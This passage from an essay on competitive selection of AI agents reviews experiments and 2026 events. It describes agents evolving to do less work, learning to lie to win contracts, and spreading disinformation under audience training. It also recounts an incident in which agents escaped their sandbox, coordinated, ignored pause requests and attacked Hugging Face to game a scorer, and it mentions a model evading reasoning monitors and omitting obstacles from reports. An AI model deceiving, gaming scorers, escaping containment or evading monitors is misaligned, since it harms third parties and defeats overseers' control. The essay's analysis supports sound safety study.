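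The agent could also bind itself to the policy without changing its values. The person who hides the Oreos does this, and so do people who put savings in accounts they can't easily open. The agent itself need not be patient. Carlsmith distinguishes labor from the values that direct it, as when a parent hires a guard to protect their children. A company can likewise employ agents with no long-term plans and reinvest the profits itself. Competition would then favor patient companies, but would put little pressure on the agents to become patient as long as they didn't control the profits.

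A long wait is riskier for an agent that keeps learning. If the assistant is rewarded only for accumulating money for 100 periods, shard theory suggests that its frugality will grow stronger while its generosity goes unreinforced, and it may no longer want to be generous when the contest ends. It might preserve its generosity by still handing out a few vouchers. If these cost 1% of its gains, its wealth would grow by 9.9% a period instead of 10%, and after 100 periods it would still have about 48% of the combined wealth.

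## Experiments with AI agents under competition

The models so far mostly use invented growth rates. Researchers have started to measure real ones by putting language models into small artificial markets and recording which agents win. Some of these experiments involve selection, while in others the agents rewrite their own instructions or the researchers retrain a model on whatever won. The others show how a competitive goal affects a single agent, so only the selection experiments can show which agents would take over a population.

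### A market that selects prompts

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market designed to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solve the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. A typical problem is to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task.

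Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance falls below zero, it leaves the market and a new agent with 1,000 units replaces it. Claude writes the new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, picked at random.

The experiments used two markets. In the first, an agent loses 500 units for each wrong answer but can write as much as it likes. In the second, mistakes carry no penalty, but the agent is charged one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. An agent therefore breaks even at 80% accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens per answer in the second. The starting agents had 37% accuracy and wrote 309 tokens per answer, so an agent loses 215 units a round in the first market or 209 in the second, and goes bankrupt in its fifth round either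 way.

The agents weren't told how the market worked, got no feedback, and had no memory of earlier rounds. They couldn't plan around the rules, so any change in the population had to come from selection or from the rewriting of prompts. To separate these effects, the researchers added a neutral condition without money, in which two random agents per round were replaced by rewritten copies of other random agents. They ran each condition ten times.

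| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding prompts with surviving descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

In the market that charged for tokens, agents evolved to do less work. Their later prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the other market included instructions to double-check calculations. Quick wrong answers earned as much as careful right ones and cost less to produce, so careful agents went bankrupt first. In eight of the ten runs, all the agents at the end descended from a single founder.

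Here selection acted on agents and changed their effort, a trait close to relentlessness. Effort rose in one market and fell in the other. The silent calculators made more profit, so a defender of the original argument could reply that competition still favored profit. But those agents didn't know that profit existed, and selecting for it produced agents that put less effort into the only goal they had.

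### What the neutral condition adds

Even without selection, Claude's rewriting tended to make prompts more elaborate, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it was about half as large as the rise in the market that fined errors. The Price equation includes this kind of rewriting bias in the transmission term and attributes only the rest of the change to selection.

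The bias probably explains less of the accuracy market's result than this comparison suggests. About 19 agents went bankrupt per run in that market, compared with 50 replacements per neutral run, so the effects of rewriting had fewer chances to accumulate. Final accuracy was significantly higher than in the neutral condition, although token use was not. The fall in the other market is more reliable, because selection there had to overcome a bias in the opposite direction.

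An earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) lacked such a control, so it couldn't separate the effect of selection from a bias in how each model writes new strategies. They had language models play a game in which players can give up resources to benefit others, and kept the better-performing half of the players in each of ten generations. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5.

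### Correlated traits

Mistakes carried no penalty in the token market, yet accuracy collapsed. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and the correlation was about as high within each condition, because a model that writes out its working gets more sums right. Biologists call these correlated traits, since selection on one also changes the other.

The Price equation gives the size of the effect. If relative fitness depends on a single trait $x$ along a straight line with slope $\beta$, and copying is faithful, then the average of any other trait $z$ changes in each generation by

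$$\Delta \bar z = \beta \operatorname{Cov}(x, z)$$

For example, suppose every extra 100 tokens lowers an agent's relative fitness by 0.2, so that $\beta$ is −0.002. Suppose also that the standard deviation across agents is 100 tokens for token use and 30 percentage points for accuracy, and that the two have a correlation of 0.82. Their covariance is then 0.82 × 100 × 30 = 2,460, and accuracy falls by about 5 percentage points a generation even if errors do not affect fitness.

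The formula also applies to the four traits. If the agents that finish the most work are also the most relentless, firms that select for finished work will get relentlessness too, and the same is true of honesty. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the correlation in their experiment is a property of the language model, since it appeared in both markets and in the neutral condition. So knowing the market's rules isn't enough to predict the side effects of competition.

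The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the token market paid for answers without checking them. Real customers would soon notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. The researchers expect verification to protect many markets, but note that in others people can't or don't check the work.

### Selection on test scores

Developers usually look at test scores when choosing which models to build on, but these scores are an imperfect guide to how a model behaves in use. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this kind of selection numerically, without language models. Each simulated model has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how much it helps on an alignment test and another for how much good or harm it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the test score but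 does harm. Models with higher scores leave more descendants.

The outcome depends mostly on the correlation $\rho$ between the two numbers. When both follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs among all possible ones is

$$\frac14 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

This is 25% when the test is uninformative, 10% when $\rho$ is 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect. Selection then discards beliefs that lower the score, including harmless ones, so the deceptive share among the survivors can grow. With an uninformative test, that share ended at 35% on average. In a separate set of runs, stronger selection barely changed the final share, which stayed between 19% and 21%.

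Eicher also tried two remedies, separately and together. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' real value when used alone. Evaluators who became better at telling good beliefs from bad ones reduced the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Combining both remedies in a population with random mutation cut the deceptive share by about 9 percentage points and raised real value, with no measurable loss in scores.

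In another version, a cluster of deceptive beliefs made up 10% of the possible beliefs and 32% of those in the final populations. This comparison overstates the effect of selection, because some beliefs from the other clusters also count as deceptive. Like Harris's theorem on deception, the simulation has the weakness that models face no penalty for holding deceptive beliefs. It is about population selection, and the trait that spreads is scoring well while doing harm. That trait is broader than lying, because no simulated model misleads anyone on purpose.

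### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) gave language models a direct incentive to lie. In its Bidding Arena, two agents compete for a contract, and a client chooses between them based only on their statements. Each agent has a private profile that lists its real costs and abilities. In one of the 50 scenarios, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly meet both conditions. GPT-4o plays the client and also checks each statement against the private profiles. In a sample of 50 sessions, human experts agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time.

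After a session, each agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once. This is self-revision, since no agent was eliminated or copied, though the researchers call it evolution. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 in all 50 scenarios. With instructions that neither allowed nor forbade lying, the six models' average win rate rose from 6% to 37% after the revision, and the share of their turns that contained a falsehood rose from 48% to 63%.

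Honesty, which is a side constraint, declined, but it had little room to fall. Before any revision, the agents already told at least one lie in 84% to 94% of sessions. The revision increased false claims per session by only about a tenth, from 3.3 to 3.7, while wins grew about sixfold. This suggests that the agents mostly learned something else, perhaps which conditions the client cared about. The starting win rates are also hard to interpret, because bidders in each seat won at most 12% of the single-round contracts even though the client was instructed to pick one of the two.

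A smaller comparison tested three models, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen, in ten scenarios where they were allowed to lie. Some agents reflected freely (the neutral condition), some were advised to win by being the best option and warned that being caught lying would ruin their reputation (the honest advice), and some were encouraged to win at all costs. After neutral reflection, Gemini and Qwen told falsehoods in 82% of their turns. With the honest advice, Gemini won every contract and told falsehoods in only about 40% of its turns. But Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session with this advice, compared with about 3.7 after neutral reflection. The advice seems to have concentrated their lies into fewer turns without making them more honest overall.

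The researchers then tested instructions that an agent had developed in one scenario in nine others. Agents that had not revised their instructions won 11% to 22% of the time. Gemini and Qwen won every time with instructions developed when agents were encouraged to deceive, while Qwen won 67% of the time with instructions developed when agents were advised to be honest. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception carries over to new tasks better than honesty does. Qwen's gap is only three scenarios out of nine, but the conclusion is plausible because a promise to meet every condition works on any client who can't check it, while an honest pitch has to suit the particular job.

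The paper also describes deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", one that rare alternatives can't displace from a population. The experiment can't establish this, because it had no population and stopped after one revision. The arena also lacks repeat business, published audits and reputations, all of which could favor honesty, so nothing enforced the warning about a ruined reputation. In the earlier example of the agent negotiating with a supplier, honest agents won work because the company could find out what they were like. The arena tested competition without that information.

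When asked afterward, agents that had reflected freely or under honest advice recognized all their own false statements. Agents encouraged to deceive recognized fewer of theirs, and Gemini and Qwen failed to acknowledge about 30%. Audits that rely on an agent's own account would therefore be least informative about agents that had learned to deceive.

Competing agents can also learn to stop competing. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Yingtao Tian in which a language model wrote strategic guidance for two agents in a market, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices. Customers lost out, as they did with the partly moral copies in the duopoly.

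### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used competition to train two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about eight billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought.

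The trained models did somewhat better with their audiences than the originals. In head-to-head comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement, Llama and Qwen models trained with text feedback beat the originals 55.9% of the time in sales and 57.5% on social media, respectively. In the one case that the researchers tested with people, participants also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

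GPT-4o then looked for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages that it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
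| Social media disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Harm increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models' instructions told them to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. This is training, and the main trait that weakened was again honesty. (Populist rhetoric may be unwelcome, but it doesn't break a rule against lying.)

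The paper's headline numbers make the increases look larger than its table does. The 189% rise in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the paper's tables show that these numbers come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised the same model's misrepresentation by 5.7%. The election figures in the abstract also combine results from two different models.

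Greater success did not always come with more harm, and harm sometimes rose with almost no gain in success. With text feedback, Qwen's win rate in sales rose by only half a percentage point, but its share of misleading pitches rose by 40%, or about four more pitches in 1,024. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. One would expect such results from correlated traits, since the correlation can differ from model to model.

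The simulated shoppers never received the watch case. A customer who did might return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, and an assistant trained on profits after returns would learn something different. Training on immediate approval is still realistic for a campaign or a social media account, because an audience often reacts to a message without finding out whether it was true.

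### Whether more capable models have more consistent preferences

None of these experiments measured consistency. It could still spread if more capable models are also more consistent, because buyers who select for capability would then get consistency too.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found support for this. The researchers, who include Hendrycks, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these events and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They asked repeatedly, with the options in both orders, to get a probability for each pair. They then fitted a model that gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $s_x^2$. The probability that a language model picks $x$ over $y$ is then

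$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a single set of utilities predicts a model's answers well, the model's preferences are close to a consistent ranking.

The fit improved with capability, measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences became rarer. The largest models had them in fewer than 1% of all groups of three outcomes, while an agent that answered at random would have them in a quarter. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, as the expected utility formula requires. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

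A fair amount of inconsistency remains. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a cycle rate of just under 1% would still mean around 200,000 cycles, although many probably involve near-ties. In open questions, even the largest models chose something other than the option they ranked highest in a substantial minority of cases.

The more capable models had more orderly preferences between outcomes, but their answers about money over time fitted a pattern that can defeat long-term plans. When models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, hyperbolic discounting fitted the more capable ones better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. For example, an agent might divide a reward by $1+0.1t$ if it must wait $t$ months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,300 in six months, which it values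 at $813. But it prefers $1,300 in 30 months, which it values at $325, to $1,000 in 24 months, which it values at $294. If it uses the same rule two years later, it will change its mind and take the $1,000.

The method also can't detect contextual values, because every question came in the same setting, a questionnaire that allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The purchasing assistant could answer consistently there and still waste money by being frugal in one job and generous in another. The forced choice also hides preferential gaps, because a model with no preference between the egg and the album must still pick one.

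Mazeika and colleagues also measured selfishness by scoring outcomes on how much they would help AI systems similar to the model spread. These scores correlated moderately with the models' preferences, above 0.5 in some cases. More capable models were less willing to have their values changed and, with some exceptions, more averse to gaining power by coercion. If these correlations with capability hold up, selection for capability would bring a mixture of traits, some of them reassuring.

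The study compared existing models and involved no selection. It also found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. Selection needs variation, so if the leading models all have similar values, competitive selection among them will change those values very little.

### Whether more capable models fail more consistently

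Other researchers have studied what models do when they fail. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that people who fear a paperclip-making superintelligence assume it will be "supercoherent". He noted that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, often act inconsistently and undermine themselves.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, turned this into a measurement. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

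$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{Bias}^2_i + \text{Variance}_i\right)}$$

where $i$ runs over the questions. For example, suppose the purchasing assistant must choose among four carriers, one of which is right, and picks the right one half the time. If its mistakes always fall on the same wrong carrier, half of its error is variance on the Brier score, one of the error measures that the researchers used. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong carriers, the share is two thirds. The assistant is equally accurate in both cases, but a consistent wrong preference explains more of its error in the first.

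The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more accurate overall. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones made errors that were more systematic on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

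They also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. This is evidence against the idea that growth alone makes a model a coherent maximizer, though only from a very simple setting.

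In a February 2026 blog post, Hägele and colleagues went further, writing that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM objects that the share of a model's error due to variance is weak evidence about whether it pursues goals. A model with a tiny error that is almost all variance counts as highly incoherent, but it might still pursue a harmful goal competently. A rock counts as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. He adds that the paper more or less assumes that models don't deceive on purpose.

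Sohl-Dickstein replied that he expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. A commenter on the post, apparently also one of the researchers, agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment is inconclusive because it groups questions by how long models reasoned about them. Difficult questions could cause both long reasoning and scattered answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by length also sorts questions by difficulty, so they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had more scattered errors but almost the same accuracy. This comparison controls for differences between questions, but a model may also reason for longer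 on attempts where it has already become confused, so long reasoning could be a symptom of the scatter.

Scattered errors differ from inconsistent preferences, because the researchers judged answers against a correct solution and not against the model's own preferences. The two can overlap. An assistant that pays for express delivery on some days and refuses it on others, with the same stock of labels, is probably wasting money by its own standards. A firm can reduce the scatter by averaging several answers. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. But ten answers use ten times as many tokens, so a market that charges for tokens would discourage averaging.

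The results therefore depend on the task. In short comparisons between two outcomes, more capable models have more orderly preferences. In long tasks, models behave less consistently as the number of steps increases, and making them larger doesn't reliably fix this. Agents at work mostly face long tasks. So a firm that selects for capability can expect an agent that ranks outcomes more stably, but it will have to select separately for one that acts on that ranking consistently over hundreds of steps.

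### Plural agents against single-goal agents

None of the experiments described here lets agents with plural values compete directly with agents that have a single goal. Researchers could adapt the market of Pilgrim and colleagues to do this with few changes. They could give ten of the 20 agents a prompt with profit as the only goal, and the other ten a prompt that also asks for honesty and good service without ranking the goals. They would need customers who can leave and a task in which these goals sometimes conflict.

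Such an experiment would need a neutral condition even more than the original did. With 20 agents and two random replacements a round, if a type starts with half the population, its share after 25 rounds has a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points from chance alone. Over ten runs, an average shift of less than about 15 points could easily be due to chance. The growth advantages in the earlier examples were often a few percent a generation, and detecting an advantage that small would take larger populations or many more runs.

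The agents would also share one underlying model and the values it learned in training. A prompt that mentions only profit doesn't remove Claude's reluctance to lie, so the contest would compare two sets of instructions given to the same pluralistic agent. To compare the values themselves, researchers would have to train two versions of a model, one rewarded only for profit and the other for several goals, and then let customers choose between them.

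## What developers and customers have selected so far

Outside the laboratory, developers choose which AI systems to release and customers choose which to pay for. This is mostly a breeder scenario, because people still decide which models to train, copy and withdraw. In 2026, some decisions by developers and customers loosened limits on AI, and others counted against agents that ignored their limits.

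### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to match safeguards to its models' capabilities. A model that could help someone make biological weapons, for example, would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It removed that commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026.

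In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its own announcement (Anthropic, 2026) put more weight on other problems. Tests often can't settle whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Claude passes most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that it is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they moved slowly. Some safeguards for more capable models may be impossible for one company to build alone. Protecting models from the most capable states is "currently not possible," according to a RAND report that Anthropic cites.

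Of the events of 2026, Anthropic's decision to drop a rule about pausing comes closest to competition removing a side constraint. But the rule constrained the company, not its agents. Dropping it doesn't make a purchasing assistant built on Claude more willing to forge a signature.

Anthropic also did not lose its place to a less scrupulous rival. The company says that it met its existing safeguards at reasonable cost, and that it changed the policy before reaching the levels where it expected trouble. Boudry and Friederich rely on human foresight to keep selection from producing ruthless AI, but foresight can also lead a company to drop a constraint before the constraint has put it at a competitive disadvantage.

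People disagree about how binding the pledge ever was. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. If so, the pledge depended on what others did, which makes it closer to reciprocity than to a side constraint. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders nevertheless think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. That would weaken the advantage Schelling saw in binding oneself,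 since rivals respond only to commitments they believe.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company must now publish safety goals and grade its own progress toward them. It must also report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic describes the goals as nonbinding, so they aren't side constraints.

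Dropping the pledge didn't mean that Anthropic would never pause. Its filing for a stock market listing in October revealed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as a refusal to slow down alone. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. On this reading, Anthropic itself is making the argument from competition, about the situation that Harris modeled. Anthropic also acknowledges the problem of heredity, warning that models could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

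### How much independence customers give agents

Customers select partly by deciding how much work to hand over to AI. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions that the survey relies on respondents' own accounts and doesn't prove that a company uses AI throughout.

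A company can also use AI regularly without letting it work alone. Economists at Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, reasoned that unsupervised agents would keep working on weekends, so AI use would be spread more evenly across the week than other business activity. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports their finding that Sunday's share of weekly AI use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

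This is some indirect evidence that firms are not rushing to remove human supervision. Although Sunday's share of use fell, the amount of Sunday use still grew if total use grew by more than about 56% over the period. An agent could also work alone through every weekday night and be idle on Sunday because nobody gave it a task on Friday. Neither survey answers nor token counts show what permissions agents have, such as whether they can spend money or contact customers without approval.

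Ramp's data are more informative about who does the selecting. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending rose only 1.65% in October. According to Inc. Russia, about 1% of the firms in the sample provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. The sample has roughly 85,000 firms, so that is about 850 buyers, many of them in technology, finance or venture-backed startups. Engineering departments account for 72% of the spending whose purpose Ramp could identify. So the customers with the most influence on developers are largely buying help with software, and buyers can often check whether software works.

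Other uses are growing, including customer support, which rose from 0.8% of that spending in June to 13.3% in October. Firms often choose cheaper models for support. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, charging for each token led to agents that put in less effort. A support department that chooses models mainly on price could also favor such agents unless it checks the answers its customers receive.

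### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of developers acting against a relentless kind of agent followed an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of them found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

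The agents rarely gave up, even on impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. As agents spent more effort reasoning, some tried increasingly risky strategies.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got the answers, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that concern about the scorer kept many of them going. The scorer didn't check how they got the answers, so the attack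 didn't improve their results.

The agents spent days of computing on something that gained them nothing, and in a market this waste would have put them at a disadvantage. They pursued a narrow goal relentlessly, but their mistake about the scorer made them worse at it. The maximizer in the argument from competition, by contrast, wins because it pursues its goal effectively.

Side constraints failed in many agents but not in all. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that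 ChatGPT uses. The constraint therefore depended heavily on context, as we would expect from shard theory. But a model with a single goal might also behave better when its instructions warn it that someone is watching.

The agents weren't very consistent as a group either. They divided up the work, but they also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Hendrycks predicted that AI systems would cooperate with one another at people's expense, and these agents did. But they weren't selfish in the sense of spreading copies of themselves, and neither account suggests that they were trying to.

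Market competition influenced this behavior only indirectly. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and that the training then reinforced it. Unauthorized communication between agents also increased. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different episode, in which an internal model built for very long tasks kept looking for ways around restrictions that had made earlier models stop and return to the user. That model had also disproved a long-standing conjecture in mathematics. OpenAI observes that the persistence that makes such models useful also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. Persistence and constraint-breaking may therefore be correlated, as token use and accuracy were in the arithmetic market, so developers who select for one can get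 the other.

METR's investigators acknowledge limits to their account. They had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more across all major AI companies. METR wants developers to record such cases and have outsiders investigate the most serious ones, including the motives behind them and how training produced those motives.

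### What OpenAI stopped and what it kept

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, withdrawing every copy, including any that had refused to join the attack. The model by Brennan and colleagues most clearly favors a strict prohibition in this case. Market forces had little to do with the quarantine, since OpenAI had never meant to sell the quarantined model.

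OpenAI also slowed its other work. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Another reason for this was early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company set teams of agents to look for ways out of its test environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that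 it now bars internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

These pauses did more to change the conditions that let agents misbehave than to discourage persistence itself. OpenAI had already paused internal use of the long-running model from the mathematics example, then restored limited access with better monitoring, which constrained the model without removing its persistence. OpenAI's changes to training after the Hugging Face incident are closer to selection against relentlessness. Scorers now reward models for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. An agent trained this way should still work hard on a task it can do, but it has a reason to stop when it can't.

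OpenAI estimates that such monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A developer that could run 120 units of work without monitoring could run only 100 with it, a loss of one sixth. If only a quarter of its computing power went to monitored work and the monitoring itself, the company would lose about 4% overall. The loss recurs, so a rival that skipped monitoring could compound its advantage in the way the market models describe, at least until it had an incident of its own.

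A pause is more like the one-time spending in the section on strategy-stealing. OpenAI says that its annualized revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter. If the two pauses, about 25 days in all, had delayed everything it sells by that long, revenue on any later date would be about 13% lower than otherwise, but the percentage gap wouldn't widen. The true loss was probably much smaller, because the company kept selling existing models while it paused the training of new ones.

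In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found problems with safety, alignment and authorization, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. This is selection in the strict sense, since OpenAI compared variants and refused to release copies of one to customers because its side constraints were weak.

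Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. In OpenAI's own tests, which Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

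OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly for how it reported its work, and then released GPT-6.2, which reports less fully than GPT-6 in at least one respect. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, since these comparisons are with GPT-6. But the results fit the concern about concealment from the Darwinian argument, since passing a test is weaker evidence about a model that is better at recognizing tests. On the other hand, OpenAI measured these tendencies and published them, which a breeder selecting blindly would not have done.

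OpenAI has also begun to sell a constraint as a feature. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra for people who have permission to look for security flaws. According to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, OpenAI trained it to work only on targets that a researcher has authorized, and based the safety test for its launch partly on the Hugging Face incident. A security firm could face lawsuits if its agent attacked the wrong company, so trust is an advantage in this market, as in the example of the agent that keeps a negotiating secret.

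### Whether restraint cost market share

If side constraints were a serious handicap, developers that accepted more of them should lose customers. The best available comparison is between OpenAI and Anthropic, although neither is clearly restrained or unrestrained. Freedom Bunker reports Ramp's figures for the share of firms that pay each company.

| Developer | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
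| OpenAI | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Anthropic | 16.6% | 44.8% |

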